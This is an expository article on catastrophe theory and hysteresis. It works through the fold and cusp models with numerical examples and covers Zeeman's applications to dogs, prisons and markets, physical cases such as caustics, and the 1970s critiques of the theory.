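# Catastrophe theory, bifurcations and hysteresis as models of abrupt behavioural change

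## How a smooth change can produce a jump that does not reverse

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that describes how a gradual change in conditions can produce a sudden change in a system's behaviour. The French mathematician René Thom developed it in the 1960s, and the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman applied it to biology, psychology and economics in the 1970s. A catastrophe here means any sudden change of state, welcome or not. The theory is part of bifurcation theory, which studies how a system's resting states and other long-run patterns appear, vanish or change as conditions vary. Behavioural researchers have mostly used one model from catastrophe theory, the cusp, in which behaviour jumps to a new state and does not jump back when the old conditions return.

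Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands is large and shallow, 1.5 metres deep on average. For most of the 1960s its water was clear, and underwater plants called stoneworts covered parts of its bed in meadows. Phosphorus from sewage works and farm streams then built up. The plants vanished as total phosphorus passed 0.20 milligrams per litre, and blooms of cyanobacteria clouded the water. In 1979 the lake's managers cut phosphorus inflow from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. The algae thinned promptly, but the water stayed murky. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues analysed three decades of monitoring records in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (2007). They found that the plants came back only below 0.10 milligrams per litre, half the level at which they had disappeared. Clear water did not cover the whole lake again until 1996.

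### A state that slides downhill

A model of such a lake needs a state variable, a control parameter and a potential. The state variable, x, is the quantity that jumps, here the murkiness of the water. A control parameter is a condition that changes from outside, slowly enough for the state to keep settling as it goes; here it is the phosphorus level. The potential, V, is a function of the state, and the controls set its shape. It helps to picture V as a landscape of hills and valleys and the system as a ball moving through it in thick treacle, so that the ball has no momentum and cannot overshoot. The rule of motion is

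dx/dt = −V′(x)

where V′ is the slope of the landscape at x. Where the ground rises to the right, x falls. Where it drops to the right, x grows, and the steeper the ground the faster the motion.

The state x is at an equilibrium where the slope is zero, because it does not move there. The bottom of a valley is a stable equilibrium, because the state slides back after a small nudge. A hilltop is an unstable equilibrium, because the slightest disturbance sends the state down one side or the other. Grasman, van der Maas and Wagenmakers (2009), in *Fitting the Cusp Catastrophe in R*, also describe degenerate equilibria, where both the slope and the curvature V″ are zero. At such a point, a small change in a control can change the number of equilibria. A bifurcation is any change in the number or stability of a system's equilibria.

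In models of a lake, a person or a group, the potential V is rarely a physical energy, and modellers do not have to measure it. They write down how fast x changes at each value of x, then integrate to get V.

### The fold

The simplest way for a valley to disappear is the fold, which many texts call the saddle-node bifurcation. It needs only one control, β. In the standard form given by the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Saddle-node bifurcation*, with the sign chosen so that the valley vanishes as β falls, the rule of motion and its potential are

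dx/dt = β − x²,  V = x³/3 − βx

For positive β there is a valley at x = √β and a hilltop at x = −√β. They are 4 apart at β = 4, 2 apart at β = 1 and only 0.2 apart at β = 0.01. At β = 0 they merge into a degenerate point. For negative β there is no equilibrium, and x falls without limit.

The control changed smoothly throughout, and so did the resting state until it disappeared. Suppose that x has fallen to −1 by the time someone returns β to 0.01. The valley at 0.1 exists again, but x is on the far side of the hilltop and keeps falling. So even in this simple equation, restoring the control does not necessarily restore the state.

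Folds are also common. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes them as generic in systems with one control, which means, roughly, that a fold survives small changes to the equations. However, the standard form of the fold has no other stable state for the system to jump to.

### The cusp

A second valley provides the landing place. The simplest polynomial potential that can have two valleys is a quartic:

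V = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax

The cusp model has two controls. Raising the normal factor, a, tilts the landscape down to the right and so favours higher values of x. The splitting factor, b, determines whether two stable states can coexist, because a positive b raises a hump in the middle. For the lake, a stands for phosphorus measured from a midpoint, so a negative value just means less phosphorus than the midpoint. Shallowness is a fair candidate for b, since *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) reports that shallow lakes can have strongly separated thresholds for collapse and recovery, while deeper lakes may respond smoothly. These matches are loose because, as Grasman and colleagues point out, the x, a and b of the standard form are in general unknown smooth transformations of what a researcher measures.

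The equilibria lie where the slope is zero:

x³ − bx − a = 0

A cubic like this has either one real solution or three, apart from the borderline cases. One solution means a single valley; three mean two valleys with a hilltop between them. A fold occurs where a valley and the hilltop merge, so that the curvature, 3x² − b, is zero too. That gives x = ±√(b/3), and putting those two values back into the cubic gives the folds:

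a = ±2(b/3)^(3/2)

With a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical, the two fold lines meet at a = b = 0 and spread apart as b grows. They enclose a wedge whose sharp point is the cusp. *Cusp bifurcation* (Guckenheimer and Kuznetsov, 2007) gives the same pair of lines, with two stable equilibria and one unstable equilibrium inside the wedge and a single stable equilibrium outside it. Thom proved that systems with a potential and at most two controls generically need only two standard forms, the fold and the cusp.

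### Once round the loop

When b = 3, the equilibria satisfy x³ − 3x = a, and the folds lie at a = −2 and a = 2.

At a = −3 there is one valley, and the state rests in it at about x = −2.10. As a rises slowly to −2, a second valley begins to open around x = 1, but this does not affect the state, which is now at x = −2. At a = 0 the two valleys are equally deep, at x = −√3 and x = +√3, and the state is in the left one. By a = 1 the right-hand valley is much deeper (V is about −4.06 at its bottom, against −0.61 on the left), but the state stays in the left valley because only the slope at its current position moves it, and a ridge still separates the valleys. At a = 2 the left valley and the ridge merge at x = −1. The cubic then factorises as (x + 1)²(x − 2), so the only other equilibrium is x = 2, and the slightest further increase in a makes the state move to the right-hand valley, close to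 x = 2.

When a is lowered again, the state returns by a different path. The left valley reopens as soon as a drops below 2, but the state stays in the right-hand valley and follows its minimum down through x = +√3 at a = 0 to x = 1 at a = −2. There the right-hand valley vanishes and the state drops to x = −2.

| a | x while a rises | x while a falls |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −2 | −2.00 | 1.00, then a jump to −2.00 |
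| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 2 | −1.00, then a jump to 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

At a = 0, x can be either −1.73 or 1.73 under the same conditions, depending only on the history of a. This dependence of the present state on the path taken is called hysteresis. The return threshold is the value to which a must go back before the original behaviour resumes, here −2. Robbin (2013), in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*, remarks that turning round immediately after a jump does not restore the earlier state. In the table, taking a from 2.01 back to 1.99 leaves x very close to 2, and a must fall by almost four more units before the original behaviour resumes.

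The loop depends on the delay convention, which assumes that a system stays in its valley until the valley vanishes. Under the alternative Maxwell convention, the system is always in the deepest valley, so both jumps would happen at a = 0.

### Smaller loops, and none

At b = 0.75 the folds lie at a = ±0.25. As a rises from below −0.25, the state follows the lower branch to x = −0.5, then jumps to x = 1 when a passes 0.25. As a falls back, the state follows the upper branch to x = 0.5, then jumps to x = −1 when a passes −0.25. At a = 0, x is therefore −0.87 on the way up and 0.87 on the way down.

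Compared with b = 3, the jump is half as high (1.5 against 3) and the loop is only an eighth as wide (0.5 against 4). In general, the height is √(3b) and the width is 4(b/3)^(3/2), so the width shrinks much faster than the height as b falls. A system can therefore make a visible jump and return after a slight reversal of conditions. Someone who changed a in steps of 1 would see the jump but could miss the loop.

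At b = 0 the two folds meet and the equilibrium is the cube root of a, a continuous curve that is vertical at a = 0. When b is negative, the curvature 3x² − b is positive everywhere, so there is only one valley. With b = −3, for example, x moves smoothly from −1 through 0 to 1 as a rises from −4 to 4, and it passes back through the same values as a returns to −4.

When b is only slightly negative, the smooth change can be steep enough to look like a jump in real data. Scheffer and colleagues therefore hold that a large shift alone is not evidence of two stable states. They also do not accept a demonstrated feedback as sufficient evidence, since a weak feedback may only steepen a smooth response. The cases they find strongest combine repeated shifts, study of the feedbacks that keep each state in place, and a model showing that those feedbacks could plausibly produce the field data.

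### A lower threshold, or no way back

In the cusp model, the jump always reverses if the control a goes low enough, so hysteresis alone does not make a change irreversible. The change is permanent only when the return threshold lies outside the range over which anyone can move a.

A model with phosphorus in it makes the difference concrete. Scheffer and colleagues give a minimal equation for a lake, which with its constants set to convenient values reads

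dP/dt = u − sP + P²/(1 + P²)

Here P is the phosphorus in the water, u is the input from outside, s is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus, and the last term is recycling within the lake, which grows steeply once P is high enough. When s is above about 0.65, the lake has one equilibrium at every input and responds smoothly. At s = 0.6 there are two folds. The lake tips into the high-phosphorus state when the input passes about 0.102 and recovers when the input falls below about 0.090. At s = 0.4 the equation has three equilibria even with no input, at P = 0, P = 0.5 and P = 2, and the middle one is unstable. A lake that has settled near P = 2 will stay there even after all outside input stops. The equation still has a return threshold, but at a negative input, which no manager can supply through the inflow. *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* (2018) uses a year-by-year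 version of this model and likewise defines a lake as irreversible if it has two stable states at zero input.

Engineers sometimes want a jump that does not reverse. *Designing an irreversible metabolic switch for scalable induction of microbial chemical production* (2021) describes a genetic circuit that should keep bacteria producing a chemical after the costly inducer chemical is gone. Mathematical analysis ruled out two simpler circuits because neither can have more than one stable state without the inducer. The paper therefore proposes adding a feedback loop in which two proteins suppress each other's production.

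Even where the return threshold is out of reach, a large enough push on the state itself will restore the earlier state. At a = 1 and b = 3, the ridge is at about x = −0.35, so anything that briefly drives x from 1.88 to below that point leaves the system in the lower valley without any change in a. Scheffer and colleagues describe an example in lakes, where a temporary but drastic removal of fish can bring back permanently clear water, provided the nutrient level is not too high. Lowering the splitting factor, b, can also restore the earlier state. With a held at −0.1, the upper valley disappears once b has fallen to about 0.41. The state then drops to the lower valley and stays there when b goes back up to 3.

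Lake Veluwe's recovery involved several of these. Fishing cut its bream, which stir up the sediment as they feed, from about 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare in the 1990s, and clear water spread through the lake only after that. The gap between 0.20 and 0.10 milligrams per litre therefore does not show the effect of phosphorus alone. Recovery also took time because the stoneworts had to build up a store of seed-like propagules before they could spread, and such a delay is different from a lower threshold. Ibelings and colleagues interpret the record as clear hysteresis but say that field data alone could not formally establish cause and effect. Researchers disagree about how far the pattern extends to other lakes. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, reject it for the standard measure of algae in the water.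 Veluwe is good evidence that a loop of this shape can occur in a real lake, but weaker evidence that lakes in general follow the cusp.

### Systems without a potential

Catastrophe theory in this classical form covers gradient systems, those whose motion follows dx/dt = −V′ or its equivalent in several variables. Along any path the potential changes at the rate −(V′)², which is never positive, so the potential cannot return to a higher value it has left. A gradient system therefore cannot cycle. *On the existence of limit cycles* (Durey, 2020) states this result for any number of variables.

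Requiring a potential excludes nothing when there is a single state variable, because any smooth rule of motion then has one. With two variables the restriction can be severe. If x and y influence one another, a potential exists only when a small increase in y affects the rate of change of x exactly as much as a small increase in x affects the rate of change of y. Predators and prey don't meet this condition, because additional prey increase the number of predators, which then reduce the number of prey. Systems without a potential may settle down, oscillate indefinitely or, with three or more variables, behave chaotically, never settling and never quite repeating. Bifurcation theory covers all of these, including transitions that have no counterpart in a landscape of valleys, such as a steady state giving way to a growing oscillation.

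The fold and the cusp can occur in systems without a potential. Guckenheimer and Kuznetsov define the cusp for smooth differential equations in any number of variables, and close to the bifurcation the essential motion reduces to one variable that follows the cubic rule. A system without a potential can therefore have two thresholds with a loop between them. However, its paths are not guaranteed to end at rest, so a state that jumps off one branch may land in a cycle instead of a second resting state.

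## The case for catastrophe theory: Thom and Zeeman

René Thom's theorem shows that systems with a potential and up to four controls have only seven generic patterns, including the fold and the cusp, however many state variables they have. In the 1970s this persuaded Thom, Zeeman and a growing number of others that a scientist could model a jump without knowing the equations behind it.

### Thom's theorem

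*Zeeman's Catastrophe Machine* (Poston and Woodcock, 1973) states the theorem and its conditions. The system must come to rest at a local minimum of a potential, with enough friction that a modeller can ignore its motion on the way there. The potential must vary smoothly with at most four controls. The pattern of jumps must also be structurally stable, meaning that sufficiently small changes to the potentials do not change its type. Near any point, the pattern is then one of seven, up to a smooth change of coordinates. Zeeman's 1976 Scientific American article, *Catastrophe Theory*, gives a standard potential for each. In the table, x and y are state variables and a, b, c and d are controls.

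| Elementary catastrophe | Controls | State variables | Standard potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | 1 | x³/3 − ax |
| Cusp | 2 | 1 | x⁴/4 − ax − bx²/2 |
| Swallowtail | 3 | 1 | x⁵/5 − ax − bx²/2 − cx³/3 |
| Butterfly | 4 | 1 | x⁶/6 − ax − bx²/2 − cx³/3 − dx⁴/4 |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ + y³ + ax + by + cxy |
| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ − xy² + ax + by + cx² + cy² |
| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | 2 | x²y + y⁴ + ax + by + cx² + dy² |

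Robbin defines the change of coordinates precisely. Two potentials are equivalent if smoothly relabelling the controls and the state turns one into the other, where the state's new label may also depend on the controls. Adding a quantity that depends only on the controls is also allowed, since it raises or lowers the whole landscape without altering any slope. Relabelling preserves the number of valleys and the way they merge, but it stretches distances. A researcher can therefore learn from the theorem that two thresholds meet at a point, but not the value at which either threshold lies.

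Thom's theorem concerns generic potentials, where "generic" means roughly "what usually happens". If a is exactly zero in the cusp potential and only b varies, the single valley at x = 0 splits symmetrically into two as b rises through zero. This one-control pattern is not in the table, because the slightest tilt destroys it. At a = 0.01, the original valley drifts to the right, and the second valley appears separately, at a fold, when b reaches about 0.088. The full cusp, with both controls free, keeps its essential form under small changes to the potential. Adding a small x³ term, for example, makes no essential difference, because measuring x from a slightly different zero removes the term.

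Robbin gives two facts that justify ignoring the exceptions. Any potential close enough to a generic one is also generic, and every potential has generic ones arbitrarily close to it. Poston and Woodcock compare the exceptions to a pin balanced on its point, which is possible in principle but nobody expects to find. However, a real symmetry can hold a system in a special state, and Zeeman counted the effects of symmetry among the theory's unsolved problems.

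### Why the number of variables hardly matters

Thom's theorem allows any number of state variables. This matters to psychologists because a brain has billions of neurons, and a theorem limited to one or two variables would be of little use. The number can be unlimited because a few controls can flatten the landscape in only a few directions at once. Around an ordinary minimum, the landscape curves upward in every direction. A valley can vanish only where the curvature has fallen to zero in some direction, and adjusting one control is enough to do this. For the curvature to vanish in two directions at the same point, three numbers must reach zero together: the curvature along each direction and the twist between them. This takes three controls, which is why the umbilics first appear in the table at that number. Flattening the landscape in three directions would take six controls.

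With four or fewer controls, at most two state variables take part in the jump. The others appear in the standard form only as added or subtracted squares, and they do not change suddenly. Zeeman relied on this when he wrote that a single behaviour axis could represent the states of billions of neurons, all changing together.

This seemed to justify a new way of modelling. Modellers ordinarily write down equations and work out the behaviour they produce, but Zeeman started from the behaviour. He listed five properties of the cusp: two modes of behaviour under the same conditions (bimodality), sudden transitions, hysteresis, a middle range that the system never occupies, and divergence, in which a tiny early difference leads to a very different outcome. He advised anyone who noticed one of these to look for the other four, and considered a process with more than one a candidate for a cusp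 model. If the process had two controls and minimised something, the theorem ruled out anything more complicated than a cusp, whatever the equations were.

By the same reasoning, Jones (1975) expected in *The Application of Catastrophe Theory to Ecological Systems* that many seemingly dissimilar phenomena would share one topological structure, which ecologists could then study in a convenient form. Zeeman argued that four controls would be enough for processes that depend on position and time, a particularly common class, because space has three dimensions and time has one.

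### Two ambitions

Thom and Zeeman wanted different things from the theorem. Thom's book *Stabilité structurelle et morphogenèse* appeared in 1972, and David Fowler's English translation followed in 1975. Its main subject was morphogenesis, the development of form, especially in the embryo. *Catastrophe Theory and Psychoanalysis*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes Thom's aim of "a formal structure that can be used to attack any morphogenetic problem". He later applied the theory to language.

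Thom wanted qualitative understanding, and he knew that many scientists thought little of it. A physicist had quoted to him Rutherford's dictum that the qualitative is nothing but poor quantitative. Thom answered with an example, which Robbin reproduces, of two theories that each predict a curve, neither of which fits the measurements well. The first curve is closer to the data on average but has the wrong shape, while the second is further away but rises and falls where the data do. Thom expected a theorist to keep the second because it was the better clue to the mechanism. On this view, a catastrophe model can be worth having even if it predicts no numbers, and it is hard to say what observation would count against it.

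Zeeman founded the mathematics institute at the University of Warwick in 1964 and, according to Robbin, coined the name "catastrophe theory". He wanted models that experiments could prove wrong. By 1976 he had built models of the heartbeat, the nerve impulse and the folding of the early embryo, and he reported that experiments by two Medical Research Council biologists, J. Cooke and T. Elsdale, appeared to confirm some of his predictions about embryos. But most of his work was in the human sciences. He looked forward to a decade of experimental tests there, and wrote that the method's true worth could be judged only after them.

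### The dog

The best-known model in Zeeman's article concerns aggression in dogs. Zeeman took from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz the proposal that rage and fear drive a dog's aggression, and that rage shows in how far the mouth opens or the teeth show, and fear in how far the ears lie back. Rage and fear are the model's two control variables. The state variable is the dog's behaviour, which ranges from outright retreat through cowering, avoidance, neutrality, growling and snarling to attack.

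Rage alone makes a dog attack, fear alone makes it flee, and a dog that feels neither does nothing in particular. Zeeman held that a dog that feels both will either attack or run, and that doing nothing is its least likely response. A graph of how likely each behaviour is for such a dog would have two peaks, one for attack and one for flight, with neutrality in the trough between them. A simpler model might instead have the two emotions cancel, so that the dog does nothing.

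The article gives no numbers, but we can illustrate the cusp formula with rage and fear in arbitrary units, a normal factor a = rage − fear, and a splitting factor b = (rage + fear)/2 − 1. The difference between the emotions tilts the landscape, and their sum raises the hump in the middle. A dog whose rage is 3 and whose fear is 0 has a state of x = 1.56, which is strongly aggressive. As fear rises to 3, x falls only to 1.41, so the dog is still attacking although the two emotions are now equal. At a fear of 5, the aggressive valley vanishes and x drops from 1 to −2. The dog breaks off and runs, which Zeeman called a flight catastrophe. If its fear now subsides while its rage stays at 3, it will not attack again until fear has fallen to about 2.2.

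Conversely, in an attack catastrophe, a frightened dog grows steadily angrier but keeps cowering until it suddenly attacks. So when rage and fear are both 3, x can be 1.41 or −1.41, and an observer needs to know the dog's recent history as well as its present mood to tell which. Zeeman pointed out that this matches common sense, since frightening an enraged dog is not the same as angering a frightened one.

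A calm dog whose rage and fear grow together shows divergence. In these units, the landscape has one valley until both emotions reach 1, and two beyond that. A very slight excess of rage or fear around that point decides whether the dog attacks or flees.

All of this came from one observation, that a dog has two likely behaviours under some combinations of rage and fear and one under others. Zeeman plotted the likely behaviours above the plane of rage and fear and assumed that they form part of a smooth surface. For two controls, the theorem allows such a surface to have only folds and cusps. The attacking and fleeing sheets must therefore join through a third sheet of least likely behaviour, making a pleat that narrows as the emotions weaken and closes at a cusp point. The method is attractive mainly because the jumps, the gap between their thresholds and the divergence all follow from this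 shape, though none was part of the original observation. However, the theorem covers only the neighbourhood of a point, so applying a single cusp to the whole range of a dog's moods requires a further assumption, though it is the simplest one available.

Zeeman used the same surface to make more easily measured predictions about tropical fish that hold nesting sites on coral reefs. The controls are the size of an intruder and the distance from the nest. A fish that meets a larger intruder while foraging flees towards home and turns to fight only when it crosses a certain perimeter. A fish that meets the intruder at the nest chases it outward and gives up at another perimeter. Because of hysteresis, the first perimeter should be smaller than the second, and both should shrink as the intruder gets bigger, which a diver could test with a tape measure.

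### The machine

Zeeman invented a toy to demonstrate a cusp. It consists of a cardboard disk, pinned through its centre to a board so that it turns freely, and two rubber bands attached to a point near the disk's rim. Each band is about as long as the disk is wide. The far end of one band is fixed to the board, and the user holds the far end of the other on the opposite side of the disk and moves it slowly about. The two coordinates of the held end are the controls, and the angle of the disk is the state. The potential is the elastic energy in the bands, and friction brings the disk to rest where that energy is at a minimum.

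For most movements of the hand the disk turns smoothly, but in one region it sometimes swings right over. The points where this happens form a diamond with curved sides and a cusp at each corner. As the held end crosses the cusp nearest the disk, the energy changes as the cusp potential does when *a* rises or falls, so the disk swings over only at the far edge, whichever way the hand is moving. Zwick (1978), in *Dialectics and Catastrophe*, adds that a good shake would send the disk over earlier, once the new minimum is the deeper one.

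The machine also shows how much a modeller can leave unspecified. Robbin admits to having no good formula for the energy of a stretched rubber band, and does not need one. Two candidate formulas give equivalent patterns of jumps if every blend of them, from all of one to all of the other, is generic. The law of force for rubber affects where the diamond lies, but not whether it has cusps.

This proves that a system that minimises a smooth energy under two controls has the five properties together. It does not prove that a dog is such a system, and Zeeman did not claim that it did. He called his behavioural models phenomenological and wrote that they could not yet be said to explain anything. They lacked a "dynamic", something that drives a dog to its most likely behaviour as tension in the bands drives the disk to its lowest energy.

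Zeeman looked for the dynamic in the brain. He argued that a mood which persists and returns after a disturbance must correspond to an attractor, a state or cycle of states towards which a network of neurons settles. He thought the limbic system, where emotion was believed to arise, was the most likely place. The argument is reasonable, but Thom's seven patterns apply to jumps between attractors that are single resting states. Zeeman noted that the brain also has cyclic attractors, such as the alpha rhythm, and that nobody yet knew the rules for jumps between them. His case for the dog model therefore rests on how dogs behave, but he reports no measurements of dogs in the article.

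### Prisons, markets and a third mode of behaviour

Zeeman and several colleagues did apply one model to data. *A model for prison disturbances* (Zeeman, 1975) is a report for the Directorate of Psychological Services in London, and *Prison disturbances* (1976) is a shorter version from a conference in Seattle. The state variable is the level of disorder in a prison, with inmates' tension as the normal factor and their alienation as the splitting factor. When alienation is low, disorder should rise and fall smoothly with tension. When alienation is high, a quiet prison should stay quiet as tension builds and then erupt, and the disorder should continue even after tension falls below the level that triggered it. The data came from Gartree, an English prison that had a series of disturbances in 1972. Tension and alienation were estimated from routine records, so both controls were at least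 measurable, unlike the dog's moods in Zeeman's model of aggression. But data from one prison in one bad year include few sudden changes against which to test the model.

The stock-market model has the same form. Its state variable is the rate at which the share index rises or falls, its normal factor is excess demand for shares, and its splitting factor is the amount of stock held by speculators compared with long-term investors. In a rising market full of speculators, a modest drop in demand can push the state over the edge of the fold and cause a crash, which is worse the more speculators there are. A plain cusp would also produce sudden leaps upward, so Zeeman added feedback to explain why recovery is gradual. A falling market drives speculators out, which lowers the splitting factor until the two sheets have merged, and prices can then recover smoothly until speculation returns. The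 idea had some influence on economists. Chiarella (2002) names Zeeman's 1974 version among the antecedents of a model in which some traders follow fundamental value and others follow price trends.

Zeeman used the butterfly, the one-variable catastrophe with four controls, to model behaviour with three modes. His fullest example was anorexia, which he studied with J. Hevesi, a psychotherapist who treated it with trance therapy. In its later phase, as Zeeman describes it, the patient alternates between fasting and gorging and cannot reach the normal eating in between. He read this as a hysteresis loop in a cusp, with hunger as the normal factor and abnormal attitudes to food as the splitting factor. He used a third control, loss of self-control, which skews the cusp, to explain why gorging begins only after about two years of fasting. The fourth control is reassurance, which the therapist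 gives during the trance. Increasing it opens a new sheet between the other two, from which the patient can return smoothly to normal eating. Zeeman reported that in a survey of 1,000 patients, only Hevesi's said they were completely cured. This is at most evidence for the therapy, since reassurance might help for many reasons and the survey did not test whether recovery follows the geometry of a butterfly.

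### Physics, where the potential is known

Zwick ranks the uses of catastrophe theory from rigorous ones, in which researchers can check the theory's assumptions, down to metaphor. Most of the rigorous uses are in physics, and the clearest example is caustics in optics. A caustic is a bright line or surface where reflected or refracted light rays concentrate, such as the pointed curve of light on the surface of coffee in a sunlit cup.

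Its shape follows from geometry alone. Light in a uniform medium leaves a wavefront at right angles. Suppose that the wavefront is a parabola made up of the points (x, x²), and consider the rays that reach a point a distance h across and k up. A ray from x arrives there if the distance between the two points is stationary, neither growing nor shrinking as x shifts slightly. Robbin gives this argument for wavefronts in general, and *Catastrophe Theory*, a set of lecture slides with the same title as Zeeman's article, works out the perpendiculars to a parabola. A quarter of the squared distance, without the terms that do not involve x, is

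V = x⁴/4 − (k − ½)x²/2 − (h/2)x

This is exactly the cusp potential, with a = h/2 and b = k − ½. The bright lines lie at the folds, where h = ±4((k − ½)/3)^(3/2). At a height of 3.5, they are 4 units to either side of the centre. Three rays reach each point between the lines, and one reaches each point outside them. The controls are the position of the point, so nobody had to guess them, and nobody had to infer the surface from two peaks in a graph.

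In three-dimensional space there are three controls, and Thom showed that a stationary caustic can have only three kinds of singular point, which match the three entries in the table that have exactly three controls. The physicist Michael Berry used the umbilics to predict new results about caustics and fluid flow, and Zeeman reported that Berry had confirmed them by experiment. These results are successes for Thom's classification, but they are not evidence about hysteresis, because all the rays are present at once and no state sits in one valley and then jumps to another. Zeeman pointed out that optics has no dynamic, and that maxima of the path count as much as minima.

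An elastic beam compressed from its ends buckles either up or down. If it buckles upward, it will bear a growing load for a while and then snap downward. Compression is the splitting factor and load is the normal factor, and an engineer can calculate the energy that the beam minimises.

Boiling is another jump for which physicists know the equation. Van der Waals's law relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a fluid:

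(P + α/V²)(V − β) = RT

Here R is a constant, and α and β depend on the substance. Written in terms of density, 1/V, the equation becomes the cubic of the cusp, with a and b as simple combinations of pressure and temperature. The high-density sheet is the liquid, the low-density sheet is the gas, and the cusp point is the critical point, beyond which there is no boiling. Water ordinarily boils and condenses at the same temperature, following the Maxwell convention, with no hysteresis. Only careful heating will take the liquid well past its boiling point and towards the fold. The equation is the same in both cases, so the cusp surface alone does not determine whether a jump will be hard to reverse.

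## The case against: the critics of the 1970s and the replies

In 1977 *Science* published Gina Kolata's report *Catastrophe Theory: The Emperor Has No Clothes*, which brought the objections of two Rutgers University mathematicians, Héctor Sussmann and Raphael Zahler, to a wide readership. Sussmann had begun the attack with *Catastrophe Theory: A Preliminary Critical Study* (1976). He and Zahler followed it with a review article in *Nature* in 1977 and a hundred-page critique in *Synthese* in 1978. They based a shorter paper, *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978), on the *Synthese* critique.

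The theory's publicity drew criticism. The mathematician Stephen Smale reviewed Zeeman's collected papers in *E. C. Zeeman, Catastrophe theory* (1978). He noted that an announcement for one of Zeeman's lectures quoted a description of catastrophe theory as the most important development in mathematics since calculus. Smale thought the theory's champions had given the public a false picture of its power.

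Zeeman and several other defenders, including Michael Berry, the physicist who had worked on caustics, quickly wrote to *Nature* with *In support of catastrophe theory* (1977). In *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, Poston (1978) complained of many errors and misquotations in the *Nature* review, and of new ones in Zahler's answer to the letters. Zeeman's Warwick colleague Ian Stewart (1983) later gave the fullest replies in *Catastrophe Theory: State of the Art and Potential Applications*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research.

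### A nation decides whether to fight

Sussmann and Zahler's main example was a model of war from Isnard and Zeeman's *Some Models from Catastrophe Theory in the Social Sciences* (1976). The state variable is the strength of a nation's military action, and the controls are the threat it faces and the cost of acting. When the cost is low, the public is united, and a greater threat brings stronger action. When the threat is serious and the cost is high, the public splits into hawks, who want strong action, and doves, who want little or none. The government shifts its policy in whichever direction gains support.

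The model uses support turned upside down as its potential, so a popular policy lies at the bottom of a valley. In the simplest version, threat is the normal factor and cost is the splitting factor. A nation facing a costly war holds back as the threat grows, then attacks suddenly, and keeps fighting after the threat has dropped below the level at which it attacked.

Thom's theorem contributes very little to this explanation, because the delay, the jump and the loop all follow from the assumptions about opinion and a short-sighted government. When the cost of war is high, support has two peaks with a trough between them. A government that only ever moves towards greater support will stay on the dovish peak for as long as that peak exists. If a grave enough threat unites the nation behind action, the dovish peak must vanish at some level of threat, and policy then jumps to the hawkish one.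 The same reasoning in reverse gives a separate, lower threshold for making peace. Anyone who knows some calculus could have derived these results without the theorem.

The theorem adds a prediction about how the two thresholds come together as the cost falls. Generically, they meet at a cusp, and close to it the gap between them shrinks as the 3/2 power of the distance from the cusp point, whatever smooth scales a researcher uses. An engineer could check this on a buckling beam, but nobody has a scale for a nation's sense of threat that is fine enough to distinguish a 3/2 power from a straight line.

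Sussmann and Zahler were therefore justified in writing that such models use no deep mathematical results. They also called the hypotheses ambiguous or far-fetched, a fair criticism of the assumption that the government is short-sighted. A real government can read opinion polls and see the other peak, and an election can replace it with a government that starts at that peak. In the model's defence, Isnard and Zeeman had offered only "modest examples" that might suggest possibilities to social scientists.

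### How much a change of coordinates can hide

The theorem holds only near one point and up to a smooth relabelling, so it cannot give the values of the thresholds. In the war model, something more basic is also unknown.

Let a be the threat and b the cost, in arbitrary units. A nation fighting over a threat of 0.5 will never stop as the cost rises from zero, because the hawkish valley disappears only when a is negative, and a stays at 0.5. But suppose the cost puts people off war as well as dividing them, so that a is the threat minus the cost. The war then ends abruptly when the cost passes 0.75.

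Each version is a smooth relabelling of the other. In both, the public is united when action costs nothing, but when it costs a lot, the public is divided for some range of threats. Under the theorem they are the same model, although they make opposite predictions about whether rising costs will end the war.

A few two-peaked graphs also cannot show how many cusps there are or where they lie. If b = 1 − (cost − 2)², opinion is united at a cost of 0 and divided at a cost of 2, as in the original model. But the split opens at one cusp, at a cost of 1, and closes at a second, at a cost of 3. Someone who had studied only the lower costs and extended the wedge to higher ones would wrongly predict that the division keeps deepening.

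*Bistable boundary conditions implying codimension 2 bifurcations* (2023) proves that if the edge of a region of control values has exactly two folds, opposed to each other as on an S-shaped curve, and no other bifurcations, then the region contains at least one cusp, unless it contains a fold-Hopf bifurcation, in which a fold coincides with the onset of an oscillation. An experimenter who finds this pattern by taking the controls all the way round the edge, and can rule out the exception, may therefore infer a cusp without observing it directly. Zeeman had no such measurements for his dogs and relied on a judgement about which moods produce two likely behaviours.

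### Missing potentials, and time as a control

Many systems have no potential function. In *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, Rosser (2003) defends the theory but calls this a serious problem for many economic models. Yves Balasko, an economist who had himself used catastrophe theory, came to believe that this would always limit its proper uses in economics.

One reply, from the economist Hans-Walter Lorenz, is that a Lyapunov function may be enough. This is a quantity that falls steadily as the system moves, although the system need not take the steepest way down. Consider

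dx/dt = −x + y,  dy/dt = −x − y

Here y pushes x up while x pushes y down, so no potential exists. Yet x² + y² always falls, at the rate 2(x² + y²), and the system spirals in to rest. Many economic models have a function that always falls like this, but a modeller needs the equations to find it, and the typical catastrophe model of the 1970s had no equations. Without a potential or a function of this kind, the modeller cannot be sure that a jump will end at rest or that Thom's list covers everything that could happen.

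Thom's list of seven catastrophes never covered all sudden changes. The Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold, who greatly extended Thom's classification, stressed that the seven are only a small part of the possible bifurcations. Stewart agreed, and blamed the belief that the list was complete on misreadings of articles for laypeople.

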